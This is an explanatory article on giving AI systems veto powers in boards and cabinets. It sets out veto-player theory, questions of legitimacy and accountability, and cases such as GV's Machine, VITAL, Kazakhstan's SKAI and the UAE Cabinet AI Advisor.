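# Veto powers for AI advisors in collective decisions: legitimacy, accountability and override

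## What is an AI veto, and how does it differ from advice?

A veto is the power to stop a proposal that would otherwise pass. The word is Latin for "I forbid". The power dates back to the Roman Republic, where tribunes could block the acts of magistrates and deny the Senate's decrees the force of law. Presidents, monarchs and upper chambers have held vetoes since, and each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council has one today. An AI veto gives this power to the output of an artificial intelligence system within a group's decision procedure. For example, if a board or council votes for a measure and the system's output is an objection, the group's own rules prevent the measure from taking effect.

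Most AI in boardrooms has no veto. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that directors use it to summarise papers, to rehearse difficult meetings and, at one company that often buys others, to argue against every deal. Pippa Begg, who runs Board Intelligence, a maker of AI software for boards, told Birchall that AI could eventually interrupt a meeting to disagree, but that a formal legal vote would be "a dangerous leap". In a survey by Begg's firm, 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions should stay with humans. A few groups have already given AI such a vote, among them Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, which has an AI board member. But a vote differs from a veto and is often weaker.

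### The power to reject

The most important distinction is between the power of resolving and the power of rejecting, which Montesquieu (1748) drew in *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty*, a book of *The Spirit of Laws*. Someone with the power of resolving can make a rule or amend one made by others, while someone with only the power of rejecting can annul what somebody else has resolved. When the second person approves a resolution, this amounts to saying that they do not intend to use their power this time.

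For example, a pension fund for city employees might have a board of five trustees, with three votes needed to pass a proposal. An AI advisor reads each proposal and its supporting papers before the vote. The fund's charter, the written rules that grant and limit a veto, allows the advisor to block a proposal. Suppose three trustees want to move a tenth of the fund into a single property venture. If the AI blocks the move, the money stays where it is. The AI cannot send the money to a different venture or cut the stake to a twentieth, because that would be resolving, or deciding how to invest the money.

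If the charter had instead given the AI one of the five seats, its "no" would count as one vote, and any three trustees could defeat it. The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for any person or body that must agree before existing policy can change. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) illustrates the difference between having a veto and having a vote with a parliament of five equal parties. No single party is a veto player, because any three of the others can form a majority without it. If three parties form a stable coalition, however, each of them becomes a veto player. The same could happen on the pension board with no change to its charter, if an AI with an ordinary seat joined two trustees in a fixed bloc that always needed its vote.

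A veto also differs from control of the agenda. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) describes agenda setters as those who put "take it or leave it" proposals to the others, and who therefore pick the option they like best from those the others would accept. At the pension fund, the agenda setter is probably the chair or the investment staff. In practice, though, a veto can also shape resolutions. This happens if the AI's objection comes with the terms on which it would lapse (say, no more than a twentieth of the fund in any one venture) and the trustees keep redrafting to meet those terms.

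Advice does not change who makes a decision or how many votes it takes. Trustees who needed three votes to go ahead before reading a warning still need only three afterwards.

### From comment to absolute veto

Between a remark that the board may ignore and a "no" that nobody can undo lie several intermediate arrangements. At the pension fund they would work like this:

| Kind | What follows an objection from the AI | What the trustees need to go ahead |
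|---|---|---|
| Comment | The objection goes into the board papers | The usual three votes |
| Duty to respond | The board must answer the objection in writing | Three votes and a reply on the record |
| Suspensive veto | The proposal waits for a fixed time, say 30 days, after which the objection lapses | Three votes and the wait |
| Veto with override | The proposal fails unless the trustees set the veto aside | A larger majority, say four of five, or a second vote |
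| Absolute veto | The proposal fails | A change to the charter itself |

A comment and a duty to respond are both advice. The duty to respond has some force, because trustees must write down why they disagree and an auditor or judge may later read their reasons, but three votes still carry the proposal on the same day. With a suspensive veto, or any of the powers listed below it, the AI's output changes what the group can do.

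An override is a procedure for setting a veto aside. The best-known example is in the United States Constitution, which lets two-thirds of each chamber of Congress pass a bill over the president's objection. Alexander Hamilton (1788), in *The Federalist 73*, defended this "qualified negative" partly on the ground that presidents would use it more often than an absolute one. A president afraid to block a law alone might still be willing to return it for reconsideration. That argument depends on an officeholder's courage, so it does not apply to software. For an AI, the better reason to prefer weaker forms of veto is that they let people correct a mistaken refusal.

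A de facto veto is advice that no rule makes binding but that the group in practice does not go against. One could form at the pension fund. A trustee who votes against the AI's warning and turns out wrong will have to explain why, but one who heeds a mistaken warning seldom will, because nobody sees the return that the fund would have earned. After some years, the AI's comments may stop proposals as surely as an absolute veto would.

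Australian courts have begun to notice the conditions in which this happens. Neely (2026), in *AI in the boardroom*, summarises a Federal Court judgment on directors of the casino company Star Entertainment. The court did not object to directors using AI to get through their papers, but it criticised a "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on AI summaries without any agreed policy. In another case, two directors asked ChatGPT, instead of a lawyer, how to remove a third, and its answer cited a clause that did not exist in the company's constitution. Neither case involved a veto, and Neely concedes that two judgments are thin evidence. Still, Neely draws a test from them that would work well for finding a de facto veto, which is whether a stranger reading the minutes could tell the AI's analysis from the directors' own reasoning.

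The number of vetoes an AI issues does not measure its power to block decisions. If nobody ever defies its comments, it can block proposals without issuing a formal veto. A formal veto may also go unused for years and still greatly influence decisions because, as Hamilton observed, people who know they may be obstructed often hold back from what they would otherwise have rushed into. For example, investment staff who have learned what the AI blocks will stop proposing it.

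### What stays in force when nothing passes

A veto can only block proposals, so it favours whatever remains when nothing passes, usually called the status quo. Tsebelis grants in a note that "default outcome" would be more exact. A review of his book from the Independent Institute, an American research organisation, cites an earlier term, the "reversion point", from a model by the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal.

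The more exact terms matter because the default is sometimes a change. If the AI blocks the property venture, the pension fund normally keeps its present shares and bonds. But the contract with the fund's bond manager might end on 31 December, and the charter might require any money without a manager to be held in cash. By blocking every proposed replacement, the AI would then move part of the fund into cash, which no trustee suggested and no vote approved. Whoever wrote the rule about unassigned money would have determined much of the veto's effect.

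Hamilton counted the veto's bias toward existing law as a merit. He answered the objection that a power to prevent bad laws can also prevent good ones by arguing that legislatures change the law too much anyway, so stopping a number of bad laws is worth losing a few good ones. Only someone who already thinks change is the greater danger would find this persuasive. Tsebelis takes no side, but points out that people who like the status quo will like whatever protects it, and is surprised that people often ignore this tautology. Tsebelis argues that having many veto players keeps public deficits high in a country used to high deficits, such as Italy, and low in a country used to low ones, such as Switzerland.

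So an AI veto protects the existing portfolio, whether it is sound or bad. If the trustees discover that one of their holdings is fraudulent and vote to sell it, a mistaken veto keeps the fund invested in it. A veto also can't prevent harm that comes from trustees failing to propose anything.

### Legitimacy and accountability

People who argue over whether an AI veto would be "legitimate" often use the word in two different senses. In the descriptive sense, used by the sociologist Max Weber, a power is legitimate if the people who live under it accept its right to decide. In the normative sense, a power is legitimate if it actually has that right, whatever anyone believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) notes that, on a widely held view, a state can have effective authority, with people obeying it, and still lack the right to rule.

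The pension fund's AI could have either kind of legitimacy without the other. Pensioners might trust it because its past warnings proved sound, although the trustees who wrote its veto into the charter had no legal power to do so. Or the city council might grant the veto properly, with full safeguards, and the pensioners might reject it after one embarrassing mistake. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) treats descriptive legitimacy as essentially a matter of trust, which is easy to destroy and hard to build. A survey can measure whether pensioners accept the veto, but it can't establish that the AI has a right to it.

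Accountability is narrower. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum that is entitled to an explanation, such as a parliament, court or audit office. The actor must disclose and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The pension trustees publish their accounts, appear before a committee of the city council, and can lose their seats. Publishing the accounts alone would be transparency, which Bovens considers insufficient because no particular forum has to examine them. The forum need not punish anyone, but Bovens insists that punishment be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

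An AI system can give reasons for its objection and answer a committee's questions. Determining whether those reasons actually caused the output is a separate, hard problem. The third part of the definition, consequences, fits worst. A system has no seat to lose and no savings to pay a fine. As Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ told Birchall, a bot "cannot be held personally responsible in law". The council could order the fund to withdraw the system, but consequences have to fall on people if they are to affect anyone who would mind them.

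Those people are either developers or operators. The developer is the company or institution that trains the AI model. The operator selects the model, writes its instructions and controls what it is shown. At the pension fund, the operator might be the fund's own staff or an outside contractor. Either could strongly influence the decision on the property venture just by choosing which papers the model is given.

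The developer's influence is harder to see. Engel reports an experiment that tested four language models on three versions of the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which one person's death would save several others. When a bystander could pull a lever, all four models favoured intervening more often than human participants did. In the other two versions, Anthropic's Claude was very hesitant to sacrifice one person for many, while the other three models were willing. Engel traces such differences to training choices that developers largely do not disclose. The result makes it unsafe to assume that two funds with identical charters and papers would get the same veto from different suppliers, although trolley problems are very different from property ventures and the experiment does not show that models would split over an investment.

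### Two other powers with similar names

In writing about AI safety, "veto" often means people's power to stop an AI or its use, which is the reverse of an AI veto. *The Veto Variable* (2026) uses it for humanity's standing power to modify, cap, suspend or terminate an AI agent or its goal. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose an "institutional veto power" by which universities and research communities could halt the transfer or deployment of AI research when there is a credible risk of weaponisation. The pension trustees have this kind of power if they can switch their advisor off, whether or not the advisor can block anything.

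The other source of confusion is refusal. Commercial AI models decline some requests, and one might decline to help a trustee write a misleading letter to pensioners. The trustee can still write the letter alone, and the board's powers are unchanged. But a badly drafted charter could turn refusals into vetoes. If it requires a risk report from the AI before any proposal goes to a vote, a server failure or a refusal to write the report would block the proposal.

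### Why grant one, and why not

The main case for an AI veto is that it may catch errors or unlawful acts that a group under pressure lets through. Suppose the mayor wants the pension fund to invest in the property venture, and three trustees owe their seats to the mayor. Those trustees have a reason to approve the investment that the AI lacks, because the AI does not need to be reappointed. Hamilton made the general argument when critics objected that one president was unlikely to be wiser than a whole legislature. He replied that the veto was justified because the legislature was fallible and the same bad motive or passion was unlikely to take hold of every part of a government at once, so the president did not have to be wiser.

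This requires the AI's mistakes to be reasonably independent of the trustees'. If all five trustees prepare for the meeting with the same model that later reviews their decision, much of that independence is gone. Mark Freebairn of the search firm Odgers raised a related worry with Birchall, that AI could become a new source of boardroom groupthink. It also matters who controls the advisor. Hamilton opened the same essay by remarking that "a power over a man's support is a power over his will", and an operator has more complete power over an AI system than any paymaster has over a person. The AI will not restrain the mayor if the mayor's office picks the model and writes its instructions.

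One objection to an AI veto is that nobody elected the system and nobody can punish it. The trustees may be mediocre, but the city can replace them. Better forecasts do not by themselves give the system a right to decide, and the philosopher David Estlund calls the assumption that they do the "expert/boss fallacy". *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) adds that handing power to unelected bodies works because those who hand it over can monitor the body, assess its performance and take the power back. The paper is concerned with systems far more capable than their overseers, but this condition already matters to a board that cannot tell a good objection from a bad one. Hamilton expected presidents to use the veto sparingly because a contest with the legislature was dangerous for them. An AI system runs no such risk, so any restraint has to come from its design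 or its charter. Because the system has no career to lose, it is hard for the mayor to pressure, but the city council also has no way to penalize it.

Advocates also have to show that a veto would do something advice would not. Sahoo and colleagues argue that, in their own field, ethics review changes little without authority to block. In their simple model, the enforceable share of responsibility shrinks as more actors join a decision, falling to about 13% with six actors and the default settings. With a veto the share is 100%, but only because the model sets it there, so the comparison assumes what an advocate would need to prove. At the pension fund, a comment is enough to catch an honest mistake, since trustees who see the error will correct it. A veto makes a difference only when the trustees have read the objection and still want to go ahead. They may be giving in to the mayor or know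 something about the venture that was never in the papers.

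## Has any group given an AI a veto?

No board or cabinet is known to have given an AI a veto in its charter or in law. The clearest case of software blocking decisions is at Google's venture capital firm, though the firm's rules seem never to have given the software that power. A smaller firm in Hong Kong reportedly promised to obey a program that barely qualified as AI. Kazakhstan has given an AI a vote on the board of its sovereign wealth fund, and the United Arab Emirates has given one an advisory seat in its cabinet, but neither AI is known to have the power to block decisions.

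### The Machine at Google Ventures

GV, which began in 2009 as Google Ventures, buys stakes in young companies. For years its investors ran every proposed deal through an algorithm they called the Machine, whose existence Axios' *Scoop* revealed in 2018. They entered the size of the funding round, the other investors in it, the company's earlier investors, its industry and the change in its valuation since the previous round. The Machine, which also held market data, returned a score out of ten and a colour. Green, which reportedly started at 8, meant go, yellow meant proceed with caution and red meant stop.

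In practice yellow usually had the same effect as red. Axios's sources did not explain why, but investors may have been avoiding blame. As with the pension trustees, an investor who defied a warning could be blamed if the company failed, as many start-ups do, while dropping the deal carried no such risk. Yellow also left the decision to the investors, and GV had built the tool because it had little trust in their judgement. Few of its early investors had experience, and the engineers it had hired to help its portfolio companies had little to do until it invested in more companies. Bill Maris, then chief executive, said in 2013 that with Google's data it would be foolish to "make gut investments".

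At first GV's investors could overrule the Machine. Three sources told Axios that by 2018 it had become a de facto investment committee. A fourth insisted that it was "just a guide" and that the partners had the final say. All four accounts could be true, because partners can keep the power to overrule a tool but stop using that power. Psychologists have studied this kind of deference to machines in experiments. Other firms, including EQT Ventures in Europe, also scored deals with software, but Axios knew of none that seemed to tie its decisions so closely to the scores.

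The main check on the Machine was that some investors manipulated the inputs until they got the result they wanted. This amounted to a bad unofficial override. A partner who openly overrules a red light has to defend the decision to colleagues. If the partner changes an input instead, the deal is recorded as one the software approved, and the firm can no longer learn from its records whether the software or its investors had better judgement.

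The Machine also scored follow-on investments, where GV put more money into a company it already owned part of. A new version of the software could turn a company's score from green to red even though nothing about the company had changed. Refusing a follow-on investment did not preserve the status quo, because an existing investor's stake shrinks when a start-up issues new shares and that investor buys none.

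GV shelved the Machine in 2022, though not because of any single failure, according to Axios' *Google Ventures shelves its algorithm*. By then the firm had nearly 40 investors managing about $8 billion. They had grown more confident in themselves and more frustrated with the software, particularly when it rejected follow-on investments as the market worsened. GV continued to use data to inform its decisions.

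All of this comes from anonymous insiders, and GV declined to comment on the 2018 story. Neither report says how many deals the Machine stopped or what became of those companies, so it is hard to judge whether the vetoes were wise. Several investors thought it might have made them miss lucrative risky bets, but people whose deals were turned down are likely to think so. The case is still good evidence that software can acquire a veto without anyone granting it.

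### VITAL at Deep Knowledge Ventures

In May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong firm that invested in biotechnology, announced that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. The firm's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, said in 2017 that VITAL was an observer and had no vote. More than a decade after the announcement, a Fergana News survey of AI board members still described VITAL as having had a vote alongside the other members. Hong Kong law would not have let VITAL be a director, because directors there must be human beings or, in some private companies, other companies.

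VITAL may have had more power as an observer than a vote would have given it. The human members reportedly agreed not to make an investment without its approval. If they kept to this, VITAL could have blocked a deal that every member supported, whereas with a single vote it would have been outvoted. This would have been a true veto, but it depended on a promise that the members could have dropped at any meeting.

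VITAL was simple software. Its maker, Aging Analytics, said that it did not use machine learning, because companies seldom disclose the data on funding rounds, patents and clinical trials that such a system would need to learn from. Instead, VITAL rated companies on 50 parameters using fuzzy logic, which lets a statement be partly true. For example, a company's trial results might count as 0.7 "promising" rather than just passing or failing. A careful analyst with a checklist could have done much the same. Kaminskiy wanted the software because so many biotechnology investments fail, and even a simple checklist can catch some bad ones if nobody may skip it.

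Much of the appointment was publicity. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey called it hype, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, called it a gimmick, since board members have to talk to one another and VITAL could not. The investments publicly linked to VITAL, such as the drug-discovery company Insilico Medicine, are ones it supported. The best evidence of a veto would be a deal the partners wanted but dropped because of VITAL, and no such deal is publicly known. The firm had stopped using the program by 2019.

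### SKAI at Samruk-Kazyna

Kazakhstan's case is much better documented. Samruk-Kazyna is the state holding company that controls much of the country's oil, uranium, railways and electricity grid, with assets that the president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, puts at $96 billion. On 26 September 2025 a system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) joined its board by decision of the government, the fund's only shareholder. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced it as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. SKAI uses a Kazakh-language model, Alem LLM, and draws on the board's decisions since 2008. Its vote covers strategic, financial and governance matters, according to Marabai (2025), in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*

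The board decides by simple majority, so SKAI's single vote does not give it a veto. When SKAI joined, there were six human members, and any four of them could pass a proposal against its vote. If the humans split three to three, the proposal would have failed even without SKAI, unless the chair had a casting vote. After a seventh human joined in December, SKAI could block a proposal that the humans favoured four to three, because its "no" would tie the vote, again unless the chair could break the tie. If everybody votes, SKAI can block a proposal only when an odd number of humans take part and they favour it by one vote. Any other member has similar power in a close vote.

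The prime minister of Kazakhstan chairs the board. In his office's account of the first meeting with SKAI, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI's role resembles an analyst's. It reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers came to 721 billion tenge over nine months, 75% more than a year earlier, and forecast that the total would comfortably exceed the year's plan. The prime minister also stressed support for domestic producers to the board that day. Birchall reports that the fund's chief executive said SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting, but there is no public sign that it voted against any of them, then or later.

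*Board of Directors and its Committees*, in Samruk-Kazyna's annual report, lists SKAI as taking part in six of the seven board meetings held between its election and the end of 2025. It is less clear what taking part involved. The board met in person only five times that year, and members voted by absentee ballot in the other 16 meetings. At least one of SKAI's six meetings must therefore have been held by absentee ballot, and a person presumably had to fill in and sign SKAI's ballot.

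The lawyer Yersain Ospanov points out in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025) that people must upload SKAI's documents, set up its participation in meetings and sign its ballots. A court might regard this as delegation of a director's functions, which Kazakh law forbids. It is also unclear whether SKAI's ballot counts towards a quorum.

The more basic objection is that SKAI may not be eligible to be a director at all. According to Birchall, Kazakhstan's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law. Under the country's company statute, a board member "may only be a natural person". In reply to an association of minority shareholders, the fund cited the special law that governs Samruk-Kazyna, under which the board consists of a chair and members elected by the sole shareholder. Ospanov finds this unconvincing because the provision specifies who elects the directors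 but not who is eligible. If it did override the general rule, the government could presumably elect a company to the board as well.

This matters to anyone who does business with the fund, because its board approves bond issues, share sales and the purchase of large stakes in other companies. Under Kazakh law, if a board decision broke the rules of procedure, a court can annul it at the request of a shareholder whose rights were harmed or a director who was absent or voted against it. The only shareholder is the government that put SKAI on the board, so a challenge would more likely come from a dissenting director, who could cite SKAI's presence as a new reason to annul the decision. Ospanov advises investors to seek written assurances that they will be compensated if a court annuls a decision because SKAI took part in it.

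SKAI's independence is also doubtful. It runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio. Vyacheslav Polovinko, a media analyst, told Fergana News that people would write SKAI's prompts and that outsiders would never learn the wording. A board exists partly to supervise management, so if the managers' staff choose what SKAI reads and how to word the question, the managers influence one of the votes meant to supervise them.

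The fund's descriptions of SKAI's role vary. Ospanov writes that the notice to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) named SKAI an independent director. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of its sustainability report, lists SKAI among the eight members but not among the four independent ones. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* calls it a platform used in the board's work. KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors of Sovereign Welfare Fund* (2025) announced in December that the board now had "eight people", which is correct only if SKAI is counted.

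SKAI remains on the board as a pilot, Birchall reports, citing a recent stock exchange filing in Hong Kong. The government elected SKAI and can remove it just as easily. SKAI has lost its main supporter, Nurlan Zhakupov, the chief executive who had called its arrival "a quantum leap" and who was in detention from 11 November 2026 on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. Smolina (2026), in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*, reports that Zhenis Kassymbek, a former mayor of Astana, became chief executive on 1 December. At a meeting the same day, Tokayev called the fund "a symbol of economic inefficiency", and the government now has a month to draw up reform proposals.

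The fund plans to extend a related set of tools, SKAI Assistant, to the companies it owns, and within two years it wants AI to support as many as 70% of decisions. That support could be as little as a summary. But if managers in those companies come to feel they can't sign anything without a favourable output, as GV's investors did, AI will stop far more decisions there than SKAI could with one vote on the main board.

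### The cabinet of the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has given AI a wider role in government but less formal power. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies from January 2026. The system was to analyse their decisions immediately and give technical advice. He did not mention a vote or a veto in the announcement, which is quoted in The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*.

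In September 2026 the UAE Cabinet launched the Cabinet AI Advisor. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, its 32 specialised AI advisors assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each matter before the Cabinet, compare it with practice abroad and make recommendations. The system also follows up on whether officials carry out decisions. Its recommendations draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources", so whoever approves the set has a good deal of influence over what ministers hear.

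At the same meeting the Cabinet approved a system "to issue Cabinet decisions", which may be more important. The government has disclosed very little about it. The system will operate "within a governed framework", with support from the Cabinet AI Advisor and from agentic AI, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. Its stated purposes are continuity and speed.

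"Issue" might mean only that the software drafts and circulates decisions ministers have already made. That role is clerical, although the software could still delay decisions if none takes effect until it has processed them. "Issue" might also mean that some routine decisions go out without ministers discussing them, in which case the AI would be exercising a power to resolve, which goes beyond a veto. The published description does not specify which meaning is intended or what happens when a minister and the AI disagree.

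A de facto veto could form here without anyone outside the government noticing. The government promises confidentiality for matters put to the system, so the public may never see a recommendation that ministers rejected, or a proposal that a ministry withdrew because the AI assessed it unfavourably. Ministers remain the only known check, and they have less time to disagree because the government wants faster decisions. However, the government boasts that it never stops, so it has little reason to want an advisor that blocks proposals.

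### Other AI board members

Most other appointments announced so far have involved observers and advisors. Fergana News lists several, and Birchall adds a recent British case:

| Year | Organisation | AI system | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Tieto, a Finnish IT company | Alicia T. | Member of the leadership of a new data business |
| 2024 | International Holding Company, Abu Dhabi | Aiden Insight | Board observer without a vote |
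| 2024 | Realbotix, an American robot maker | Arya, a humanoid robot | Advisor to the board |
| 2026 | Lloyds Banking Group, Britain | An AI agent | Agenda planning and analysis before meetings |

Some groups may have stronger arrangements that they have not announced. Freebairn, the headhunter who worried about groupthink, told Birchall in November 2026 that he knew of boards that had given a bot a seat and a vote, though this was "very uncommon". McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, whose firm administers around 30,000 board meetings a year, said that some boards had reportedly used AI to break a stalemate. This is close to the opposite of a veto, because a tied proposal already fails and the AI's vote changes the result only if it is a "yes".

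### Why company law wants human directors

The rule that stands in SKAI's way is common, and it exists because directors have duties as well as powers. They must take care over decisions and put the company's interests before their own. If they don't, the company or its shareholders can sue them, and courts can ban them from being directors. None of this works on software, and, as McEnteggart put it, nobody can vouch that a bot is "fit and proper" to sit on a board. The ban on delegation, which Kazakhstan applies to board members, has the same purpose. Shareholders chose a particular person to exercise judgement, and that person should not be able to hand the work to somebody the shareholders cannot hold to account.

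In *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), the law professor Zhaoyi Li argues that AI systems could serve as independent directors, always in a minority, because they might be less beholden to management than current independent directors. Li accepts that statutes would have to drop the requirement that directors be natural persons, and wants term limits, a minimum number of human directors and a right for shareholders to sue the AI. Shareholders would probably recover little from an AI with no money unless the law also required insurance or made the developer or operator pay. Heminway, who reviews the proposal in *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (2026), is not persuaded to recommend an AI director to any board, but asks how different Li's artificial directors are from the AI tools that human directors already rely on.

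Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, may go further than Li. It has announced plans to legislate for an "Artificial Intelligence Company", which AI would direct instead of people. Heminway wrote in late October 2026 that Delaware was still working on this. An AI in charge of a company could make decisions as well as reject them, so whether humans should have a veto over the AI would become the more pressing question.

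### How a veto can arise without a seat

The natural-person rule restricts who may be a director, but it does not stop human directors from agreeing to act only when software approves. They could do this in several ways, which differ mainly in who can undo them.

The weakest form of AI veto is a board resolution. Directors might resolve to make no acquisition that a given model rates as high risk, which is roughly what Deep Knowledge Ventures is said to have done. The majority that passed the resolution can usually repeal it, even at the meeting where it wants to make a risky acquisition. The directors then have to hold an extra vote and may face some embarrassment, but they can still make the acquisition. If shareholders put the same rule into the company's charter, the directors can't repeal it alone.

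An AI's veto is stronger when it is part of a contract with an outsider. Suppose a bank lends to a company on condition that it makes no large acquisition unless a named model estimates the risk to be below a certain level. The directors are all human and can vote as they please, but if they go ahead with an acquisition despite a higher estimate, the company breaches its loan agreement and may have to repay at once. Only the bank can waive the condition, and it has no duty to put the company's interests first.

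Such arrangements can conflict with the directors' duty to think for themselves. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgement, but they do not breach that duty by following an agreement the company has properly entered into, or by acting as its constitution authorises. Neither exception would cover a director who obeyed the model out of habit.

The Machine's power over GV's partners came from habit. No contract bound them, and at least one insider believed that they had never given up the final say. A veto of this kind is hard to challenge because it has no clause that a court could strike down or shareholders could repeal, and the people who follow it can sincerely deny that it exists.

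## What does adding a veto do to a group's decisions?

A new veto can shrink the range of changes a group can make or leave it the same, but it can never widen it. The effect depends on what the new veto holder would accept, what the people who already had to agree would accept, and which policy is in force when they vote. George Tsebelis developed the theory of veto players to analyze this in parliaments and presidencies, but it applies equally well to a pension board.

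### Veto player theory

In the theory, each participant has an ideal point, the policy they like best, and chooses whichever of two policies is closer to it. The winset is the set of proposals that can beat the status quo under the group's rules. If every member has a veto, for example, the winset contains only the proposals that every member prefers to the status quo. The core is the set of policies that no proposal can beat. When the options form a line, as tax rates do, political scientists also call the core the gridlock interval.

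Giving someone a veto changes nothing if their position lies between those of people who already have vetoes. Suppose two parties in a coalition can each block changes to a tax rate, which is now 36%. One wants 20%, the other wants 30%, and they are considering a cut to 28%. The halfway point between 36% and 28% is 32%, so anyone whose ideal rate is below 32% prefers the cut. That includes both parties, so it must also include a third party that wants 25%. The same reasoning works for any other pair of rates, because whenever the two original parties are on the same side of the halfway point, everyone between them is too. The third party would therefore never veto a change that the other two had agreed on. Tsebelis calls this the absorption rule and proves that it also holds when policies differ in several ways at once.

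The French presidency illustrates both sides of this rule. The government's ordinances, a kind of decree, need the president's signature. When the president belongs to the parliamentary majority, the signature is usually a formality. But when François Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances. The majority had to pass the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, over which he had no veto.

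Counting vetoes is a poor way to predict gridlock. If the veto players' positions can be placed on a single line, only the two furthest apart determine which changes can pass. Tsebelis predicts that policy will be hardest to change when there are many veto players, they want very different things, and the members within each one are united.

Tsebelis, in *Changing the Rules*, applies the theory to constitutional amendments in more than 100 democracies. One chapter, *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, shows how decision rules affect the core, the set of policies that the group cannot change. Whatever the players' positions, adding a requirement for change, such as an AI veto, never shrinks the core, and adding an alternative route to change, such as an override, never enlarges it. A small core makes change possible but does not guarantee it, so a board that abolishes its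 AI veto may still change nothing.

### The pension board on a line

Suppose the five trustees of the pension fund disagree about how much of it to hold in property. Their ideal shares are 2%, 4%, 5%, 7% and 9%, and a proposal needs three votes to pass.

Without an AI veto, the fund always ends up at 5% if the trustees keep voting. The trustees who want 5%, 7% and 9% can vote to raise any lower share, and those who want 2%, 4% and 5% can vote to cut any higher one. At 5%, two trustees want more and two want less, so neither side has the three votes needed for a change, and the gridlock interval is the single point 5%.

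Now the charter gives an AI an absolute veto. The AI's ideal point is 3%, so it allows only changes that bring the share closer to 3%.

- If the share is above 5%, three trustees vote to cut it to 5%. This also brings it closer to 3%, so the AI does not object.
- If the share is between 3% and 5%, three trustees want an increase, but the AI blocks it. No more than two trustees want a cut, so that fails as well.
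- If the share is below 3%, three trustees and the AI all support some increase.

The gridlock interval has grown from the single point 5 to the range from 3 to 5.

Suppose the charter also lets four of the five trustees override the AI. If the share is below 4%, the trustees who want 4%, 5%, 7% and 9% all support a small increase and can force it through. At 4%, the trustee who wants 4% no longer supports an increase, and the other three are one vote short. The gridlock interval shrinks to 4–5%. Considering the two routes separately gives the same answer. The trustees can change any share outside 3–5% with the AI's consent, and with four votes they can change any share outside 4–7% without it. A share is stuck only where these ranges overlap, because both routes fail there.

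The table shows where the fund ends up if the trustee who wants 5% chairs the board and makes a single proposal:

| Share in property now | No AI veto | Absolute AI veto | AI veto with override by four of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | Just under 4% | 5% |
| 3.5% | 5% | 3.5% | Just under 4.5% |
| 4.5% | 5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 8% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the first row, the absolute veto lets the share rise, but not to 5%. The AI's ideal is 3%, one point above the present 2%, so it accepts any rise that stays below 4%. In the second row, the chair needs the vote of the trustee who wants 4%, and that trustee would rather keep the share at 3.5% than raise it above 4.5%.

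The AI veto changes nothing in the bottom row or from any other starting point above 5%. It would also change nothing if the AI's ideal point were 5%, the same as the middle trustee's. An existing veto can make the AI's redundant, which is called absorption. If the city treasurer already had a veto and wanted 2%, the gridlock interval would run from 2% to 5%, and an AI with an ideal point of 3% would add nothing to it.

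When the veto does matter, it helps some trustees at the expense of others. At 3.5%, the two most cautious trustees keep a share they prefer to 5%, even though the other three outvote them. These two have a good reason to support the AI veto even if they think the AI has poor judgement.

Absences also make an override harder. If one trustee is ill, a four-vote override needs the vote of every trustee present. Tsebelis notes that the European Parliament has had the same problem with amendments that need the support of a majority of all its members. When a third of the members are away, such an amendment needs three-quarters of the votes cast.

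Gridlock also gives more freedom to whoever interprets the existing policy. Suppose the fund's written policy calls only for "modest" property holdings, and the investment staff let the share slip from 5% to 3.5%. Three trustees propose restoring it, but the AI vetoes this, so the staff have changed the policy without a vote. Tsebelis makes this argument about judges and civil servants. The European Court of Justice, for example, made its most important decisions on European integration while national governments needed unanimity to pass laws, and became less active once a qualified majority was enough.

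### Evidence from governments

Tests of veto player theory have had mixed results. Tsebelis examined 75 significant laws on working time and conditions that 15 Western European countries passed between 1981 and 1991, and found fewer of them where the veto players were further apart. A study he co-authored on budgets in 19 rich countries from 1973 to 1990 found a similar pattern. But a study of Irish bills from 1949 to 2000 found only a marginal effect, and another, on whether 17 democracies ratified 52 international labour conventions, found no support for the theory.

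Many of these studies covered one country or one kind of law. In *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) used a much larger sample. From more than 1,000 reports by country experts, they collected about 5,600 reforms to welfare, labour, tax and economic policy in 13 countries over 20 years. They estimated each party's position from its election manifestos, then tested whether governments made fewer reforms each year when their most extreme parties were further apart.

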